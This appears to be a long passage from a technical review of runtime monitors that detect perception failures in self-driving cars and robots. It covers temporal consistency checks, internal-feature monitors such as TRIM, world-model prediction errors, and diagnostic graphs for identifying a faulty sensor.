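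Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was moving sideways. When a class lasted long enough for a short history to accumulate, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane. None of these predictions showed her crossing the road. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

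Her positions contained the information the system needed. The NTSB's road measurements suggest that she walked roughly 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres per second. One second of uninterrupted tracking would have shown sideways movement several times larger than a typical LiDAR error.

An instability alarm could have come early enough for the operator to prevent the collision. A rule that allowed only one change of class within two seconds would have raised an alarm 4.2 seconds before impact, or 3.8 seconds if it counted only the LiDAR's classes. According to the NTSB, full braking about two seconds before impact would have stopped the SUV in time. The operator was looking down at her phone until one second before impact, and the system gave no audible warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. An alarm at 4.2 seconds would have given her about two seconds to look up, recognise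 the danger and brake.

Slowing down might also have been enough to avoid the collision. Volvo simulated the crash with the SUV's own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations because it arrived later and she had time to walk clear.

However, the alarm could not have corrected the predicted path, because frequent changes of class show that the class is unreliable, not that someone is about to step into the lane. The system would also have had to respond to the alarm, and Uber had designed it to delay and limit braking. When it detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. It then began to slow only gradually, since it did not brake hard for a crash it could no longer prevent. We can't tell from one crash how often classes switched on uneventful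 drives, so it is hard to know whether Uber could have tolerated an alarm at every switch.

A monitor that relied on the tracker's history would have lost its evidence whenever an object's assigned class changed. To keep it, the monitor would have needed its own record of which detections were close together, regardless of class.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The new version differed in several ways, so the simulation does not show how much the preserved history contributed.

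### Checking a whole image with optical flow

A segmentation network assigns every pixel a class, such as road, car or person. It doesn't produce boxes or tracks, so a monitor needs another way to predict the next frame, such as optical flow.

*Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving* (Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a check as a monitor for cars. The network segments two successive frames, and separate software calculates the optical flow between them. The monitor then warps the first segmentation, moving each pixel's class label by the flow at that pixel, to account for the motion of both the camera and the objects. It measures how well the warped segmentation overlaps with the new one for each class, then averages the results.

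For example, if the warped pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels, the new one covers 900, and they share 800, the overlap is 800 / 1,100, or 0.73. A perfectly steady segmentation would score 1. The test needs no human labels. Researchers also use it to evaluate networks, as in *MCDS-VSS* (2024). *SASVi* (2025) applies optical flow in the same way to surgical video, where labels are scarce, and notes that scores based on the segmentations alone ignore what is in the image.

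Varghese and colleagues measured how closely this consistency correlated with accuracy from frame to frame. They tested five networks on three Cityscapes videos and one from CamVid, another street dataset. The 17 correlations they report range from 0.54 to 0.97, with a median of 0.81. Frames with unstable output therefore tended to be less accurate, but the link's strength varied with the network and the video.

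The Cityscapes videos had no human labels, so "accuracy" there means agreement with HRNetv2, the most accurate of the five networks. An error that HRNetv2 shared with the tested network would have counted as correct.

Consistency was also a poor way to compare networks. On all three Cityscapes videos, ICNet was steadier than ERFNet but less accurate. On the first, ICNet and DeepLabv3+ had the same consistency, 72.7 out of 100, but accuracies of 52.6 and 64.5. A monitor would therefore have to compare a network's consistency with that network's normal level.

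Occlusion also causes trouble here. When a car moves aside, the road behind it comes into view, and those pixels have no counterpart in the previous frame. One remedy is to calculate the optical flow in both directions and ignore pixels that don't return to their starting point. Varghese and colleagues mention an earlier stability measure, based on object outlines, that its creators dropped because it was too sensitive to occlusion. Errors in the flow can also look like errors in the segmentation.

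*Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* (2021) proposes another measure of consistency and reports that it is more accurate than measures based on flow. The measure also helped predict accuracy on unlabelled frames better than the network's confidence alone. The researchers also tested the measure on correct, human-made segmentations, which scored close to 1. A monitor's designer could run the same test to find out how much apparent instability comes from the scene and the measure itself.

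### Tracking segments to find false ones

Optical flow gives one score for the whole image. *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2019) instead assesses each segment, a connected area of one class. The software shifts each segment by its last movement and matches it to the segment it overlaps in the next frame. It can also match segments across short gaps, because a false prediction or occlusion can make a segment disappear and reappear.

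Researchers recorded properties of each predicted segment, such as its size, shape and average uncertainty, over up to 11 frames. A second model predicted from this history whether the segment overlapped no real object or area of the same class. Its best AUROC was 0.860 on VIPER, a set of scenes from a computer game, and 0.887 on real scenes from KITTI. A model that used only the average uncertainty in a single frame reached 0.740 on VIPER and 0.758 on KITTI.

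Only part of this improvement came from the extra frames. On KITTI, the best model type, gradient boosting, gained little from a longer history, and a simpler linear model trained on human labels had its best AUROC with a single frame. However, the researchers had only 142 labelled images and suspected that longer histories led to overfitting. The method scores only segments that the network has produced, so it can't detect objects that the network missed.

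The tracking results help explain why short-lived output is a weak sign of error. On VIPER, segments lasted 4.4 frames on average, but those with at least 1,000 interior pixels lasted 19.9. Small segments often disappear quickly, so a monitor that flagged every segment that disappeared within half a second would mostly flag small or distant objects. A time limit that depends on segment size would make more sense.

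Developers can also train a network to be steadier. *An Unsupervised Temporal Consistency (TC) Loss* describes a training objective that penalises unstable segmentations. Kang and colleagues retrained their street-camera detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker check, after filling in missing boxes from neighbouring frames. Its mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. Better and steadier output helps the planner, but a monitor calibrated on the old network would need new thresholds. If training has mainly made the output smoother, the remaining errors may also be harder to detect, because a network can reduce the penalty by repeating the same mistake in every frame.

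## Abrupt changes in a network's internal features

A check for unstable output can't flag a pedestrian the detector never finds. The detector's internal features may still change when she steps into view, or when heavy rain starts to affect the network. A monitor could compare features from one frame to the next, much as it can compare features between sensors. But features change whenever the scene does, and a car's surroundings change all the time.

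### Turning a frame into a vector

Each layer of a detector produces a stack of grids called channels, and each channel responds to a different learned pattern. A layer with 128 channels on a grid of 200 by 200 cells produces 5.1 million numbers per frame. That is too many to store and compare over a long sequence, so the monitor summarises them.

The shortest useful summary is the average of each channel, which gives 128 numbers in this example. In TRIM, Yatbaz and colleagues compute each channel's average, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. Another option is to divide the grid into quarters and summarise each separately, which keeps a rough record of where things are.

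All these summaries lose detail about small objects. Suppose a pedestrian raises one channel from 0 to 5 in four of its 40,000 cells. The channel's average rises by only 0.0005, and the 95th percentile stays about the same. The maximum rises to 5 only if nothing else in the scene already produces a value that high.

### Using a sequence of vectors

The simplest method is to measure the distance between the feature vectors of successive frames. This distance is almost never zero in a moving car, so the monitor has to compare each measurement with the usual range. If the distance is normally 0.10 with a spread of 0.02, a distance of 0.20 is above normal by five times the spread. The method needs no labels, but it detects only the moment of change. If mud hits the camera lens, the features jump once and then settle, so the distance returns to normal while the lens is still dirty.

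A monitor can instead predict the next frame's features and measure how far the actual features are from the prediction. On a bird's-eye-view map, it can shift the previous features to account for the car's own motion. The car in the cyclist example moves 1.39 metres between frames, so the shift is almost three cells if each cell is half a metre wide. Channel averages have no position to shift, so a monitor that uses them needs a learned predictor that takes the car's speed and steering as inputs. A network that predicts how a scene will develop, often by predicting future features, is called a world model.

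The third method is to train a classifier on short windows of frames labeled by whether the detector made an error. The classifier can learn which changes are harmless and can use features that stay the same as well as those that change. But its alarms are harder to explain than those triggered by a large distance.

### When features and errors don't match

When a car enters a tunnel, the camera image darkens within a few frames, and walls and a ceiling replace open space in the LiDAR data. Many of the network's features change at once, even if the detector still finds every vehicle. A sharp turn has a similar effect, because the scene rotates relative to the sensors. The monitor can correct for the rotation, but not for the buildings and road users that come into view.

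The features of an image patch can also change while its pixels stay the same. *Efficient Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Models via Static-Dynamic Disentanglement* (2026) tracks the features of individual patches in a network that controls a robot. For one patch with constant pixels, the cosine similarity between its current and initial features fell to 0.5 after one step. Such networks mix information from across the image, so movement elsewhere probably altered the patch's features.

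A network's features can also stay steady when they should change, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the network fails to respond. Deeper layers can be especially steady. *Predictive-Corrective Networks for Action Detection* (2017) gives the example of a unit that responds to a face regardless of its pose or position, so the unit's value stays the same while the pixels change.

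Abrupt changes can still be useful warnings. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a simulated car whose driving network made errors in heavier rain than it had trained on. A monitor that detected the start of the rain could have warned of these errors.

### TRIM, a monitor trained on sequences

TRIM monitors CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, on nuScenes and leaves the detector unchanged. For each frame, it computes five statistics per channel from two early blocks of the network, which have 128 and 256 channels, to produce a vector of 1,920 numbers. A small temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters along the sequence of vectors, estimates the probability that the detector has missed something in the latest frame. TRIM uses only current and past frames, so it could run in a moving car.

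A frame counts as failed if any road user in the corridor ahead of the car has no matching detection. A detection matches if it has the right class, a score of at least 0.1 and a centre within 3 metres of the road user's centre. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor on 22,507 frames and tested it on 6,019 frames from other scenes, including 918 failed frames.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall (%) |
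|---|---|---|
| **Detector's confidence** | 0.436 | 95.7 |
| **Confidence averaged over four frames** | 0.423 | 95.9 |
| **Distance from failure-free training frames** | 0.617 | 87.4 |
| **TRIM, one frame** | 0.686 | 81.8 |
| **TRIM, four frames** | 0.704 | 75.9 |

Confidence did worse than chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which tends to raise the highest score in the frame. TRIM did better on both measures with four frames than with one. The extra frames are the likely cause, since the two versions had the same features, labels and training settings.

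The improvement is too small to make the alarm useful by itself. At 95 per cent recall, TRIM flags 872 of the 918 failed frames, but also about 3,870 of the 5,101 sound ones. Its precision is about 18 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for an alarm that flags frames at random. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only about 4 per cent of the unflagged frames had failed, but TRIM leaves only about a fifth of all frames unflagged at this setting. At 50 per cent recall, the false alarm rate falls to 23.9 per cent and precision rises to about 27 per cent.

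The reduction in false alarms also depends on which layers the monitor uses. When Yatbaz and colleagues added a third, later layer, using four frames still raised AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692, but the false alarm rate at 95 per cent recall barely changed, from 82.6 to 82.7 per cent. With eight frames it fell to 77.4 per cent. The two-layer version was the best of seven layer combinations they compared on the test scenes, so its results may slightly overstate its performance. The reported variation comes from repeated training runs and doesn't show how much the results would change with different scenes. The two-layer monitor's AUROC on the validation scenes was 0.736, which differs from its test result by more than the gain from using four frames.

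TRIM learns from sequences of features, but the experiment does not test whether abrupt changes reveal errors. The extra frames could help because they average out noise, or because they show that the scene has been crowded for a while. Some results suggest that the signal changes slowly. The three-layer version predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as current ones, with AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.692, and still reached 0.668 for misses 2.5 seconds ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues note that errors which persist from frame to frame may contribute to this. The labelled frames are also half a second apart, which is long enough for features to change considerably even when the detector is working properly.

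To isolate the effect of abrupt changes, researchers could train one monitor on the features averaged over four frames and another on the same averages plus the differences between frames. If the second monitor did no better, the differences would have added nothing.

TRIM runs quickly. Its temporal network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a graphics card. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using it as one source of evidence among several.

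### Whether features add anything to the outputs

A monitor needs access to the detector's internals to read its features, which may not be worthwhile if simpler information works as well. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) distinguish the features' marginal value, which is how well they predict failure by themselves, from their incremental value, which is how much they improve a monitor that already uses the system's outputs and the vehicle's state.

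For example, suppose a car is turning in 200 of 1,000 frames, and perception fails in 80 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800. A monitor whose features indicate turning could flag all 200 turning frames, which would catch two thirds of the failures with a false alarm rate of about 14 per cent. The features would have clear marginal value, but no incremental value if the monitor already had access to the steering angle, because the steering angle would produce the same alarms.

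Advani and colleagues tested this on two systems. LaneSegNet draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images. The researchers counted a frame as failed if the predicted lanes that matched real ones were off by more than 0.5 metres on average. VAD plans the car's path from camera images, and a frame failed if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds. The researchers then trained small networks to predict each system's failures from different information.

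| Information used (AUROC) | Lane mapping | Path planning |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal features** | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| **Outputs, plus vehicle state for planning** | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| **Both** | 0.811 | 0.917 |

Internal features predicted failure well, but simpler information did better. For lane mapping, this was 167 numbers calculated from the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length, curvature and smoothness. For planning, it was only 24 numbers describing the planned path, the driving command and the vehicle's state. Adding the internal features to this information gave no statistically clear gain for either system. For lane mapping, AUROC changed by −0.014 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Training a separate monitor on the features and combining its score with the simpler monitor's raised AUROC by 0.007, also within the margin of error.

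The planning result may partly reflect how the researchers defined failure, because the planned path is both an input to the simpler monitor and part of that definition. They therefore also tested failures that depend on information the simpler monitor lacked. For plans that touched the edge of the road when the human driver's path did not, the AUROC was 0.780 with features, 0.818 with the simpler information and 0.802 with both. For plans that passed within a metre of another road user, it was 0.705 with features and 0.703 with the simpler information.

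Whether internal features outperform simpler information can depend on the choice of baseline. In a test that counted either a large path error or a collision as a failure, a monitor using internal features scored 0.844. That was higher than monitors using the planned path and command (0.815) or the vehicle's state and command (0.753), but lower than a monitor combining all the simpler information (0.900).

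When failure was defined as a heading error of more than 10 degrees, the driving command alone had an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads. The network's features reached 0.910, but every monitor was close to chance on sharply curved paths. Much of the high score therefore came from distinguishing turns from straight driving, and any monitor that uses abrupt changes risks the same problem.

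The audit's lane-mapping test measures error only for lanes that LaneSegNet found, so it doesn't show whether features could help detect missed objects such as pedestrians. Features might be more useful in those cases, where the output contains no trace of the object. Advani and colleagues also used single-frame features and fairly simple monitors, so features from a sequence of frames or a more complex monitor might reveal something they missed.

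TRIM addresses missed objects, but Yatbaz and colleagues compared it only with confidence scores and a novelty measure. If crowded frames produce more misses, a monitor that used the number of detected objects, their distances and the car's speed might do much better than confidence scores. Without a comparison against such a monitor, the results show that TRIM is useful on its own, but not that it adds information beyond these simpler measurements.

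### Direct tests of sudden change

There is little direct evidence that a sudden change in features reveals a perception error. The closest test is *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), which used attention maps to monitor a lane-keeping network in simulation. These maps show how much a small change in each pixel of the camera image would alter the steering angle. They are not the network's features, but computing them requires access to its internals.

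One of the scores was the average value of the current map, and another was the average change since the previous map. In each one-second window, the monitor took the highest score and compared it with a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms in normal driving. The test included 349 failures in which bad weather, poor light or faults that the researchers had introduced into the network caused the car to leave the road.

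| Average over one, two and three seconds before failure (%) | Recall | Precision | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average value of the map** | 89 | 55 | 83 |
| **Change since the previous map** | 99 | 44 | 85 |

The F3 score combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. The change score detected more failures than the average value, but a larger share of its alarms were false, so its advantage in F3 was small. That advantage came entirely from the milder weather tests, where the change score reached 80 and the average value 72. In extreme weather and with faulty networks, the average value did slightly better.

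The change score may also miss some changes, because the published formula averages increases and decreases across all pixels, and these can cancel out. If the network's attention moved from the left lane marking to the right one with the same strength, the score would be zero. But Stocco and colleagues describe their scores as strictly positive, so their software may have used the size of each change instead.

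### Prediction errors of world models

More recent work uses the prediction error of world models, mostly for robot arms. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on successful runs of a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. The model predicts the next features from recent camera images, joint positions and motor commands. The monitor can use either the prediction error or the model's uncertainty estimate as an alarm score.

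The prediction error classified 87.9 per cent of test runs correctly, and uncertainty classified 92.0 per cent correctly. A method that estimates how probable the current features are in normal operation reached 89.3 per cent. These differences are too small to rank the three methods, because there were only 16 test runs and each accounts for about 6 percentage points. Two simpler methods that reconstruct or match individual states scored much lower, at 61.0 and 66.4 per cent.

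Ward and colleagues suggest that prediction error is less reliable because a prediction can be right by chance even when the situation is unfamiliar. Uncertainty can cause false alarms. In one run, it rose when the robot began to grab a cable and then stopped, which was harmless but uncommon in the training data. Most failures in the study were dropped cables, so the results provide little evidence about whether the robot's perception was wrong.

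*Foresight* (2026) describes another approach for robots, in which a classifier learns to recognise failures from a world model's predicted features. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) covers several monitors that compare predicted and observed changes, again mainly for robots that handle objects.

The evidence from driving is less encouraging. Jaiswal (2026), in *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, trained a small world model on the recorded positions and speeds of road users. The model uses 2.5 seconds of driving to predict a feature vector for the next 2.5 seconds. Its average prediction error was highest (2.01) when the car was stopping at a traffic light with no vehicle ahead, and next highest at the start of several kinds of turn. The error was lowest (1.41) when the car was following another vehicle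 in its lane.

These are ordinary manoeuvres, so a monitor that treated high prediction error as a failure would often raise an alarm at junctions. The network did not receive the car's planned path, which would have made some of the turns and stops easier to predict. Jaiswal aimed to find complex scenes, not errors, and the score identified them only moderately well. Its average precision was 0.512, compared with 0.436 for chance and 0.489 for an untrained network.

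A poorly designed test can make prediction error look much more useful than it is. *Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) uses prediction error to find driving clips that people should review. Its network sees a clip with half of each image hidden and predicts the features of the complete clip, rather than the next frame. When the routine clips came from nuScenes and most of the clips worth reviewing came from other datasets, average precision was 0.89, against 0.50 for chance. When all the clips came from nuScenes, it fell to 0.29, against 0.24 for chance.

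The score mainly distinguished between datasets, separating nuScenes from the other two with an AUROC of 0.965. A classifier trained on human labels reached an average precision of 0.50 on the nuScenes clips using the same features, so the features did contain relevant information. The nuScenes test had only 83 clips, but the same problem could affect a failure monitor if its normal frames came from one city or camera and its failures from another.

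World models can also be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the model's prediction error during operation and using it to correct the system's estimate of its own safety. For a perception monitor, a large prediction error shows only that the prediction and the features disagree, and the monitor needs further evidence to tell which is wrong.

A convincing test on the road would need both frames with the detector's errors labelled and the unlabelled frames between them, since nuScenes has about 12 camera images per second but labels for only two. Researchers could then check whether sudden changes in the features predict errors among frames with similar turning, speed and lighting, and whether they improve a monitor that already uses the detector's outputs.

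### Rules about features

Temporal logic can express rules about features as well as detections. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, the feature vectors that a trained network produces for images. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor measures the distance between the current image's embedding and the closest reference. If the distance is below a threshold, the monitor treats the situation as present. Engineers therefore don't need a separate detector for every condition in a rule.

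In one example, the reference images show an object that a robot has not yet grasped. The rule is:

*Always, the current image must be within 0.409 of at least one reference image.*

Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last distance breaks the rule, and in that frame the robot has grasped the object. The distance rose by 0.047, 0.029 and 0.024 between frames, so it broke the rule after the smallest increase. The rule therefore tests how close an image is to a reference, not how abruptly the features change.

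Kapoor and colleagues compared such rules with the true state of a simulated vehicle that had to reach some places and avoid others. The rules had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85. A more cautious threshold for recognising that the vehicle had reached its goal raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

In three simulated robot tasks, the average F1 score was 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the best competing method. On recordings of real robots, the rules scored 0.813, while a small vision-language model from 2024 scored 0.390. The monitor identified the correct order of steps in four of five recordings. It failed on the fifth because the embeddings of the steps were too similar.

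On the road, this kind of rule might help prevent false alarms. If the current image resembled reference images of tunnel entrances, the monitor could allow a larger change in features for the next second. The rule would probably be less useful for finding a missed pedestrian, because someone 30 metres away fills only a small part of the image and may hardly affect the image's embedding.

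## Combining the signals to find the faulty sensor

When a camera and a radar disagree about how far away a car is, at least one of them is probably wrong. The vehicle can correct the error only if it can identify the faulty sensor, and relying on the wrong one would make matters worse. Antonante and colleagues therefore separate fault detection, which is deciding whether anything has failed, from fault identification, which is deciding what has failed and how. Identification matters during a drive because some failures are more dangerous than others, and afterwards because designers and regulators need to trace the cause.

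### Why two sensors are not enough

Suppose a test passes if two sensors agree and fails if they don't. A camera and a LiDAR allow only one such test, and a fault in either sensor makes the test fail. Adding a radar allows two more tests.

| Faulty sensor | Camera–LiDAR | Camera–radar | LiDAR–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Camera** | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **LiDAR** | Fail | Pass | Fail |
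| **Radar** | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| **Camera and LiDAR, different errors** | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Camera and LiDAR, same error** | Pass | Fail | Fail |

With three sensors, a fault in any one of them produces a distinct pattern of test results. Two simultaneous faults are harder to identify. If all three tests fail, at least two sensors are wrong, but the results don't show which ones. If the camera and the LiDAR make the same error, the pattern is the same as for a radar fault, so the monitor would flag the radar, the only correct sensor, as faulty.

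Antonante and colleagues adapt a rule from research on computers that test one another. If faulty components can agree with each other, identifying up to k faults requires at least 2k + 1 components. Identifying one faulty sensor therefore requires at least three sensors, and identifying up to two requires at least five.

The third sensor also has to measure the property in dispute. Radar measures distance and speed well but is poor at telling a cyclist from a pedestrian, so it may not be able to settle a disagreement between two other sensors about an object's class.

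### The precedent of satellite navigation

Aircraft have used this kind of reasoning since the mid-1990s, according to Blanch (2012). A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance to each satellite in view. It needs four distances to calculate its position, because it must solve for three coordinates and its clock error. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains that any further distances allow a consistency check. The technique is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM.

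A receiver needs five satellites to detect a bad one and six to exclude it, according to *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitor (RAIM)*, a guide from NBAA, a US business aviation association. SatSleuth, a satellite navigation website, describes how a receiver with five satellites can calculate five positions, leaving out a different satellite each time. If the measured distance to one satellite is badly wrong, the positions differ, which reveals a fault. But four distances are only just enough to fix a position, so each set of four fits its own position perfectly, and the receiver can't tell which set excludes the bad satellite. With six satellites, each set has five distances, so the receiver can check whether they are consistent, and only the set without the bad satellite passes.

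For both satellites and car sensors, detecting a fault takes one more measurement than there are unknowns, and identifying it takes two more. The distance to a car ahead is a single unknown, so two sensors can detect a fault and three can identify it. The extra measurement can also come from a different kind of instrument. According to a US Navy manual on the website Navy Flight Manuals, a barometric altimeter, which estimates height from air pressure, can replace one of the satellites.

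The analogy fails when neural networks interpret the measurements. A known equation links each satellite's distance to the receiver's position, so RAIM can bound the position error. Blanch gives a horizontal limit of one nautical mile worldwide. No such equation links the pixels of an image to the presence of a pedestrian. A missed pedestrian is also absent from the list of detected objects, so there is no number whose error could be bounded.

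RAIM also assumes that only one satellite fails at a time, according to the training site Aeroclass. That is a poor assumption for detectors, since the camera and LiDAR detectors both missed 31 per cent of labelled objects in the nuScenes analysis by Cao and colleagues.

Cars also have less time to react than aircraft. The *ARAIM milestone 2 report* by the ARAIM TSG, a group of US and European experts, requires an advanced version of RAIM to warn the pilot of dangerously misleading information within six seconds during certain landing approaches. A car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time.

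### Diagnostic graphs

A perception system has other modules besides its sensors' detectors, and the tests themselves can be wrong. Antonante and colleagues handle both complications with a diagnostic graph. They first list the system's modules, such as the camera detector, and each module's outputs, such as its list of obstacles. The graph has a node for every way a module or output can fail. For example, an output might miss an object, put it in the wrong place or give it the wrong class.

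Relations connect these nodes. One relation is a test that compares the camera's list with the LiDAR's, and it connects the failures that could make the test fail. Other relations express what the designers already know, such as that a wrong output means the module that produced it has failed.

Their simplest example has three modules: a LiDAR detector, a camera detector and a fusion module. One test compares the LiDAR and camera lists, and another compares the camera and fused lists. Suppose each test fails whenever either of its lists is wrong.

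| What has failed | LiDAR–camera test | Camera–fusion test |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Pass | Pass |
| **LiDAR detector** | Fail | Pass |
| **Camera detector** | Fail | Fail |
| **Fusion** | Pass | Fail |
| **LiDAR detector and fusion** | Fail | Fail |

If both tests fail, the fault could be in the camera detector alone, any two of the three modules, or all three. If at most one module has failed, it must be the camera detector.

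That conclusion can be dangerously wrong because fusion depends on the detectors. Suppose the camera detector finds a pedestrian, the LiDAR detector misses her, and fusion drops her from the final list. Both tests fail, and the simplest explanation is a faulty camera detector, even though it is the only module that was correct about her.

Antonante and colleagues offer three ways to infer the faults from the test results. The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results. It needs no training data, but it would make this mistake.

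The probabilistic method looks for the most likely explanation. Suppose the LiDAR detector fails in 10 per cent of frames and the camera detector independently fails in 2 per cent. Fusion fails in half of the frames where the LiDAR detector fails, and never otherwise. The probability that only the camera detector has failed is 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.018. The probability that the LiDAR detector and fusion have failed but the camera detector has not is 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.049. The second explanation is almost three times as likely, so the method would correctly identify the LiDAR detector and fusion as having failed.

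This method can also allow for unreliable tests. In the model that Antonante and colleagues use as their main example, the probability that a test passes is the product of one factor for each failure it covers. The factor is 1 − d if the failure is present and 1 − a if absent, where d is the test's chance of catching that failure and a is its chance of a false alarm. If d is 0.9 and a is 0.05 for both detectors, the test passes 9.5 per cent of the time when one detector has failed and 1 per cent when both have.

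This is backwards for joint misses, because matching lists make the test more likely to pass. Antonante and colleagues recognise that shared failures can make a test give the wrong result, and a designer could use a different formula in the graph to account for them.

The learned method uses a graph neural network. Each node starts with a few numbers, such as a test's result or how often a failure occurred in the training data. The network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, then predicts which failures are present. Training requires labelled examples of failures, and the predictions are harder to explain.

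### Results in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested these methods on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. They monitored the LiDAR, camera and radar detectors and the fusion module. They used eighteen tests to compare the outputs in pairs and flag different numbers of objects, different classes, or positions at least 2.5 metres apart. The scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck, and two turkeys on the road.

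The graph had 16 possible failures. If every test worked perfectly, the results would always identify up to five simultaneous failures. If a test could pass when everything it covered had failed, the limit would drop to three. If a pass could never be trusted, the results would not be guaranteed to identify even one failure.

They also built a version that joins the graphs from two successive moments and adds tests over time, such as comparing the obstacles a sensor detects with those it detected previously, after allowing for movement. The table shows how often each method was right about whether a given failure was present.

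| Correct verdicts (%) | Sensor comparisons only | With tests over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Mark every failure that a failed test covers** | 84.9 | 83.9 |
| **Mark the less reliable module, using a fixed ranking** | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| **Smallest explanation** | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| **Most likely explanation** | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| **Best graph neural network** | 92.8 | 93.2 |

The probabilistic method did best, with an accuracy of 93.3 per cent, or about one wrong verdict per sample. High accuracy is easy to achieve here because most failures are absent most of the time. Without the tests over time, the method's precision was 85 per cent and its recall 67 per cent. The journal version by Antonante and colleagues gives the results with the tests over time for each scenario. In the traffic cone scenario, 90 per cent of the method's verdicts on outputs were right, but it found only 34 per cent of the actual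 output failures.

The fixed ranking did almost as well. It put the radar first, then fusion, the LiDAR and the camera. With 165 test samples, the gap of 0.9 percentage points between the ranking and the probabilistic method is only 24 verdicts out of 2,640. The researchers also split their samples randomly into training and test sets, so a test sample could come from 0.3 seconds after a training sample, which probably favours the methods that learned from training data.

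Adding tests over time helped three of the eight methods and made the other five less accurate. In theory, joining graphs over time can't reduce the number of failures that the tests can identify, but unreliable tests can still add mistakes. The clearest benefit was in precision, which rose from about 90 to 97 per cent for the best method's verdicts on outputs. The experiment included no run with only the tests over time, so it can't show how much they achieve without the sensor comparisons.

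Detecting a fault was easier than identifying its source. A simple rule that treated any failed sensor comparison as a fault correctly classified 89.1 per cent of samples as faulty or sound. The probabilistic method reached 88.5 per cent accuracy for faults in outputs but only 64.9 per cent for faults in modules, partly because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A vehicle could therefore use the simple rule to detect faults and the probabilistic method to identify their causes.

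In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera detector didn't, and the monitor identified the camera's miss 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but the LiDAR and camera detectors both missed it, so no test failed and the alarm stopped until the radar could detect the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would treat an obstacle as unlikely to have vanished just because it left one sensor's view.

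### Using the past in place of a third sensor

When two sensors conflict, a prediction based on earlier frames can serve as the third measurement. Suppose a car was 33 metres ahead in the last frame and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, it should be 32 metres ahead. The radar now measures 32.1 metres and the camera estimates 40. The radar and the prediction agree, and the camera disagrees with both. In the three-sensor table, this pattern indicates a camera fault, provided the differences are large compared with the normal errors.

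Zhou and colleagues propose using internal features to find the faulty sensor. A network would predict the current fused features from those of earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion. The monitor would then convert the camera and radar features into a comparable form and measure how far each is from the prediction. If the camera features are far from it and the radar features are close, the camera is probably at fault. They describe this step as optional, for cases where the current frame isn't enough to tell which sensor is wrong. They have not evaluated the framework.

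This method can flag a working sensor as faulty when something new appears. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and only the camera detector finds her, a prediction based on earlier frames still shows an empty road. The prediction therefore agrees with the LiDAR detector, which missed her, rather than with the camera detector. With a visibility check, the monitor can ignore the prediction wherever the view was blocked a moment earlier.

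### How much each sensor affects the fused result

Identifying the faulty sensor matters most when the fused result depends heavily on that sensor. Zhou and colleagues measured this dependence in five networks that combine camera and radar. CRN and RADIANT detect objects, and the other three estimate depth. They disturbed the front camera's images and the radar points separately, using nuScenes data. The table shows the change from each network's undisturbed result.

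| Network and measure | Strong vertical motion blur | Radar distance errors of 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CRN, average precision** | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| **RADIANT, average precision** | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| **RC-PDA, depth error** | +175% | +21% | +4% |
| **DORN, depth error** | +333% | +17% | +2% |
| **Cam&mmWave, depth error** | +412% | +13% | +3% |

All five networks performed far worse when the camera was disturbed than when the radar was. Blur and radar errors have no common scale, so the exact ratios depend on the strengths the researchers chose. But losing 70 per cent of the radar points is not a mild fault, and even the weakest vertical blur reduced RADIANT's precision by 20 per cent.

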